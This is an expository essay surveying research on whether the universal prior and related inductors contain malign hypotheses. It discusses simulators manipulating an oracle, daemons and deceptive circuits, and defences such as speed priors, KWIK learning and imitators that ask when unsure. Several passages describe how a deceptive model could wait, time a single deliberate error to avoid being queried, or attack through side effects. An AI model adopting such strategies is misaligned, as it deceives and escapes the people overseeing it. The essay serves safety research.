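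The universal prior comes in when the universe is infinite. There may then be infinitely many originals and infinitely many simulations, and it no longer means anything to say that most oracles are simulated. Some measure has to replace counting, and the universal prior provides one by favouring universes, and moments within them, that have short descriptions. Simulators could then succeed with a single copy, if they ran it somewhere that was easy to describe. Matolcsi finds it reasonable to weight universes this way but very odd to do the same for moments. A friend who accepts the idea told him that humanity had benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, since people near it are easier to point to. (A commenter noted that the hottest objects are still astronomical.)

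Matolcsi thinks it has mostly been a distraction to ask whether life could arise in a tiny program or how anyone could reason about an uncomputable prior. If the answers count against Christiano's agents, the simulators could instead live in a universe like ours and run more simulations.

He finds two faults in how the humans used their oracle. One is that its probabilities differed from theirs. A farmer whose planet the aliens are about to take over protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that this would be a good point if the farmer existed, but that a simulation that used little compute would contain only the oracle and what it observes. Kosoy hopes to rule out this sort of disagreement.

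Matolcsi doesn't think agreement would be enough, because simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with the value of influencing a whole universe's future. He puts more blame on the question the humans asked. They wanted to know how likely their president was to approve of each decision, when they should have asked for expected values, which also account for how much depends on being right. The choice between war and surrender matters far more in the real universe than in a simulation of it.

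Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation that will end soon after he finishes writing, possibly with a message of thanks in the sky. He would still turn down a $100 bet that the message will appear, because the money would be worthless if he won. He makes decisions almost entirely as if he were in the real world.

Some readers doubted that the oracle could learn anything useful about the simulators' values. They argued that for every civilization that rewards surrender, another might reward war, so the incentives would cancel. Matolcsi replied that the simulators share at least one interest, because they would all like humans to hand power to an AI that works out what the simulators are likely to value and then serves those values.

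A more basic objection is that an oracle clever enough to advise on a war would not be easily convinced by such speculative reasoning. Few people change their plans after hearing the simulation argument. Defenders reply that people know very little about what simulators would do. If a theory of simulators could predict the exact values of physical constants that nothing else explained, it might convince people too. Nobody has such a theory, but the thought experiment assumes that the oracle could develop something comparable.

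Matolcsi expects that none of this will matter in the real world in the intermediate term, because more ordinary problems make a truthful oracle hard to build and dangerous to rely on. His remedy has the same weakness as importance weighting. To report expected values, an oracle needs a value for each possible outcome, and simulators could exploit any mistake in those values just as the aliens exploited the overvalued region of space.

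## Limits on computation, and learners that ask when unsure

Taylor's last group of ideas in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* starts from the fact that people predict one another fairly well without a theory of alien civilizations. If an inductor had limited computation, it might model the person in the sealed room and leave out the rest of the universe, so nobody would have to decide in advance which parts of space matter.

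### Charging for running time

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant that has a simpler formula:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / t(p, x), over all programs p that print x.

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time halves a program's weight, just as an extra bit does. In Schmidhuber's version, an extra bit reduces the weight about as much as quadrupling the running time does. Unlike the universal prior, both versions can be computed, though not in polynomial time.

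Suppose modelling the room takes 10^30 steps and running a universe until it contains aliens takes 10^90. The aliens' program then loses a factor of 10^60, or about 200 bits, which is more than the 50 bits it saved through the anthropic update in the earlier example.

But 200 bits may be a small part of the total. A program that models only the room needs a description of the person's brain, while a program that runs our whole universe needs only the laws of physics, a starting state and a pointer to the right place. Xu suggests in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the whole universe may take fewer bits to specify than Earth alone, because it began more simply. If a direct description of the person took a billion extra bits, programs that run whole universes, including universes with aliens, would still dominate the speed prior.

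A fixed time limit would be stricter. Readers of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discussed an inductor that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. One of them objected that the limit would usually rule out our own universe too, since simulating it takes so much computation. The inductor would then have to use some efficient program that predicts well without describing the world literally, and that program might be a reasoner with goals of its own. The reader who favoured the limit replied that most science outside particle physics also relies on approximations that need little computation.

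Taylor expected the speed prior to fail because a zoo-Earth hypothesis doesn't have to simulate a universe. A program could take a description of physics and apply something like a logical inductor, MIRI's algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The program could then estimate how many planets like Earth are zoos without simulating them. Taylor thought such a program could be both short and fast.

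A commenter asked how the program would know what to predict. Aliens choose the bits on a zoo Earth, so the program has to predict their choices, which seems to require simulating them after all. The commenter is right that estimating the number of zoos is not enough, because a manipulative message needs specific wording. But a program might reason in general terms about what civilizations want, as Matolcsi's oracle does, and write the message itself.

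This takes extra code and time. The program also has to reproduce x, so it needs a model of the person as well as its reasoning about zoos. A program with only the model would be shorter and faster, unless the abstract reasoning also made the person easier to describe. Taylor shows that alien hypotheses need not be slow, but gives no reason to think they would outweigh a simple local model.

The same hope came up when Michael Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, offered prizes for comments on an AI design that used a speed prior. Christiano won $35 for a comment about simulated aliens who turn a simple model of the world into a fast approximation of it. He also called it plausible that the computationally simplest model of a box would be a physical model of the box. Cohen replied that his design does not rely on this.

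### Weight sharing

Taylor's remarks on neural networks concern a much heavier penalty on computation. A convolutional network, a type often used on images, applies one small filter at every position, so all positions share the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The Game of Life also applies one local rule everywhere, and two layers of simple on-off units, with 23 weights in total, can calculate one tick for a grid of any size. A network deep enough for 1,000 ticks needs only 23,000 weights. Large networks of this kind can therefore represent whole worlds compactly, as short programs can.

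Without weight sharing, every cell needs its own 23 weights at every tick. A grid of a million cells would need 23 billion weights for 1,000 ticks, and training would have to set each one correctly. Christiano told Taylor that networks like this are probably benign. Under the speed prior, a thousandfold increase in computation adds a penalty of about 10 bits, whereas without weight sharing it requires a thousand times as many weights.

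Taylor suggested looking for a version of the argument that covers networks with weight sharing, which are the networks that matter in practice. Christiano (2018) says in *Open question* that almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity, and gives weight sharing as his example.

### Whether an efficient program can contain an agent

Taylor wrote two other posts in 2017 about daemons, agents that arise inside a search or learning process and pursue goals of their own. The earlier one, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, describes an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can design the rocket itself, or simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens might design a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots programmed to serve them.

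In her toy model, a design works only if its hash starts with 100 zeros. A hash function scrambles strings in a way that is very hard to reverse, so the agent can check a design but would need about 2^100 attempts to find one. The aliens know two working designs, one loyal and one treacherous. The agent cares more about reaching Neptune than about loyalty, so it accepts the treacherous design.

The aliens succeed only because they know something the agent doesn't. Taylor finds this strange for an ideal agent, because the agent is running the computation that contains the aliens. If the agent could learn everything they know, it would ignore their message and choose the loyal design. A commenter suspected that an agent could extract this knowledge, but only by giving up some efficiency.

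In the later post Taylor decided that her argument probably doesn't hold in general. She thought that even maximally efficient agents would contain daemons and would spend some of their resources on an "immune system" against them. She hoped that this would put no agent at a disadvantage, since any daemon that took over would need an immune system too. But stronger protection could take many more resources, because the overhead might compound from level to level, as when a country, its cities and their residents all spend money on security. An overhead of 10% at each of 20 levels would multiply the total resources needed by 6.7.

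In 2018, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a given problem, such as predicting his behaviour to some level of accuracy, can be a daemon. A circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops, so its size measures all the computation it does. Christiano suspected that the smallest one cannot be a daemon, because a daemon has to think about whether to predict well, and a circuit that predicted well without this reasoning would be smaller.

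He had no proof and saw a serious obstacle to finding one. The natural method would be to show how to build a smaller circuit from any daemon. But a daemon's parts might be cryptographically scrambled, and then no efficient procedure could separate the useful calculations from the rest.

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term inner alignment, argued in September 2019 that the smallest circuit can be deceptive for some problems. A fast program that faces many different tasks may have to learn each one, because it has no room to store all the answers. The limit on size applies only to the program that does the learning, so it doesn't ensure that what the program learns is free of daemons. A later review of *Open question* called his argument "a promising framework for a negative answer".

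### One error within the bound

Limits on computation are meant to keep malign hypotheses out. Another approach is to make the predictor safe even when some are present. The well-known bound on a universal predictor's total error might seem to ensure this safety already.

If the true process μ has a description of K bits, it contributes at least 2^(−K) μ(x) to the universal prior, so M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(x) for every string x. Suppose that a predictor which gave probability p to the bit that actually came next loses log₂(1/p) points. Probabilities multiply along a string, so the losses add up, and

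total loss of M − total loss of μ = log₂ [μ(x) / M(x)] ≤ K.

The speed prior also reduces the honest program's weight for its running time t, so the limit becomes K + log₂ t. This is why the limits Filan and colleagues prove grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

Suppose K is 1,000 and a malign program has 2^100 times the weight of the honest one. The two agree until one crucial bit, when the malign program prints a 1 and the truth is 0. The inductor gave the truth a probability of about 2^(−100), so it loses 100 points. It then discards the malign program and predicts well afterward. Its loss is only a tenth of what K allows, even if the humans handed over their government because of that one bit.

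The two readers who discussed time limits in 2025 disagreed about this. The one who favoured a limit trusted the inductor because of its error bounds. The other replied that a hypothesis with its own goals can also have an excellent average score, and can wait any length of time before making a deliberate mistake. The second reader was willing to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bounds rule that out.

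### Declining to answer

Just before the crucial bit, the honest and malign programs disagree about what comes next, and a learner could treat this as a warning. Kosoy, the commenter who had proposed making source code easy to refer to, hoped this would bring the honest hypothesis's probability close to that of the malign ones. Kosoy then suggested a way to handle the remaining uncertainty.

The system would learn what a human teacher wants by predicting the teacher's behaviour, but would give little weight to times when its hypotheses disagree. They can't disagree all the time, because each observation made when they disagree counts against the hypotheses that predicted it wrongly. If they start to disagree next June, the system could still learn the teacher's goals for the period before then. Kosoy thought these would be instrumental goals, such as keeping resources that are useful for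 many later purposes.

Taylor compared this with KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008. A KWIK learner must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", and the aim is to limit how often it does the latter. The simplest KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations and answers only when they all give the same answer. Each time it declines and then sees the true answer, it eliminates at least one hypothesis. With N hypotheses, one of them true, it declines at most N − 1 times and never makes a mistake.

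Taylor considered the approach decent if people are satisfied with instrumental goals and use the resulting system to help build a better one. It wouldn't work for her original use of an inductor, because the learner would make no prediction for the message that the humans wanted to read a year early. The approach suits a system that imitates a person one action at a time and can ask that person what to do next.

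Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed such a system in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their imitator keeps a weighted list of models of the human it is copying. It uses a model only if that model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator takes the first action with probability 50% and the second with probability 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it asks the human to act.

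They tested it on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. It asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model, with prior weight w, has at most an α/w chance of ever dropping off the list of serious models. While it stays on the list, the imitator asks less and less often, and events that would be very unlikely with the human in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. This directly addresses the risk of a single disastrous error. But the proofs assume that one of the models describes the human exactly, and someone has to choose α without knowing w.

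### A hypothesis with a 100-bit lead

Suppose again that a malign model starts 100 bits ahead, so that the honest model has a weight of about 2^(−100). If α is one in a thousand, the imitator ignores the honest model and takes the malign action. If α is 2^(−110), the honest model has at least a 99.9% chance of staying on the list. At the crucial moment the two models share no action, so the imitator is certain to ask. The human's answer to that one question eliminates the malign model.

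Christiano doubted that there would be only one such model. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021), he pointed out that if the shortest malign model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there could be about 2^100 malign models simpler than the honest one, since anyone can make more by adding bits to the shortest. If each misbehaved at a different time, the imitator would have to ask roughly 10^30 questions, which would take 4 × 10^22 years at one question per second. The proven limit, which applies to the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, is even worse. With these values of α and w, it is about 10^131 for each available action. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether it can be improved.

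Cohen expected many malign models to make false predictions at the same moments, when these would have the greatest effect, so that one question would eliminate all of them. Spreading out the false predictions would exhaust the humans' patience with questions, but a model that misbehaved early would be eliminated and gain nothing. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid a crowded moment, when the imitator is likely to ask. Hubinger thought the models might coordinate. Cohen answered that they never interact, and that any that cooperated would benefit defectors just as much. His best guess was that malign models need more bits than honest ones, because they have to work out the truth and also decide when to deceive.

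Kosoy calculated the number of questions for a simpler case, in which the human's behaviour is deterministic and there are only two possible actions. Let ε be an upper limit on the combined prior weight of the malign hypotheses, and δ a lower limit on the weight of the honest one. The learner discards everything lighter than δ. It acts if the hypotheses for one action outweigh those for the other by more than ε, or if only one action has any support left. Otherwise it asks. Each early question eliminates about half the remaining weight, but later ones may eliminate only one hypothesis each. The total is roughly

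log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With a 100-bit lead, ε/δ is about 2^100. Christiano thought there was a significant chance of a ratio at least that large.

Kosoy, who calls this method confidence thresholds, at first expected the ratio to be manageable, reasoning that if a malign simulation explained our laws of physics far better than anything else, we would probably be in one and would have bigger problems than AI. Kosoy later withdrew this argument because a malign hypothesis can also explain why the AI finds itself at a point suitable for an attack, which makes the bridge rules much shorter. The ratio could then be enormous even if nobody is simulating us, and asking would be impractical.

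Kosoy also pointed out that a hypothesis might attack through the physical side effects of running it, without making a prediction the learner could question. The best protection Kosoy knew of was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

### Removing the lead

Kosoy next proposed changing the prior so that malign hypotheses would have no advantage. The new prior would still choose the laws of physics by simplicity, but it would draw the bridge rules at random from machines that need little computation, and it would allow those machines long descriptions. A short bridge rule would then help little. Christiano found this approach somewhat frightening, because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy replied that most flaws would be harmless, since attackers who benefited from a flaw would tend to have the same flaw themselves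 and so aim at the wrong targets.

Christiano proposed in 2020 that a system should learn a better prior from people. He argued that choosing a program at random is a poor way to form beliefs, and that any agent with time to think will find a better one. The universal prior may predict best by handing over to an agent that has a better prior and its own goals. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates this with a version of Python that ignores any character not typed ten times in a row. The shortest way to write nearly any program in it is to spell out the one command that runs ordinary Python and then write the rest normally, which loses any safety features of the awkward language.

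If a system started with a prior as good as the agents', it would have no reason to defer to them. Nobody can write down such a prior, so Christiano wanted people to judge how plausible a set of background assumptions is and what it implies about the data. A machine would then search for assumptions that are plausible and fit the data. But useful assumptions might fill far more text than anyone could read, so people would need trustworthy help to judge them.

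Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, deny that malign hypotheses have any lead. They first argue that a system that gained total control over humanity would be a very poor imitation of a human, since no human has ever done so. This is a good reason to expect an advanced imitator to behave like a human most of the time, but by itself it doesn't rule out a single exception, which a limit on total error would permit.

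Cohen and Hutter raise the earlier objection against Christiano that a program could sample important situations directly, without describing any agents. They add that the agents would also have to pick out the right sensor, so using agents gives no advantage at that step. In the earlier count, the agents did have an advantage because they chose among N important sensors instead of M possible places, but a program without agents would get the same advantage. Cohen and Hutter also consider the agents' plan impractical and its reward extremely abstract, which would make a universe that carries it out harder to specify.
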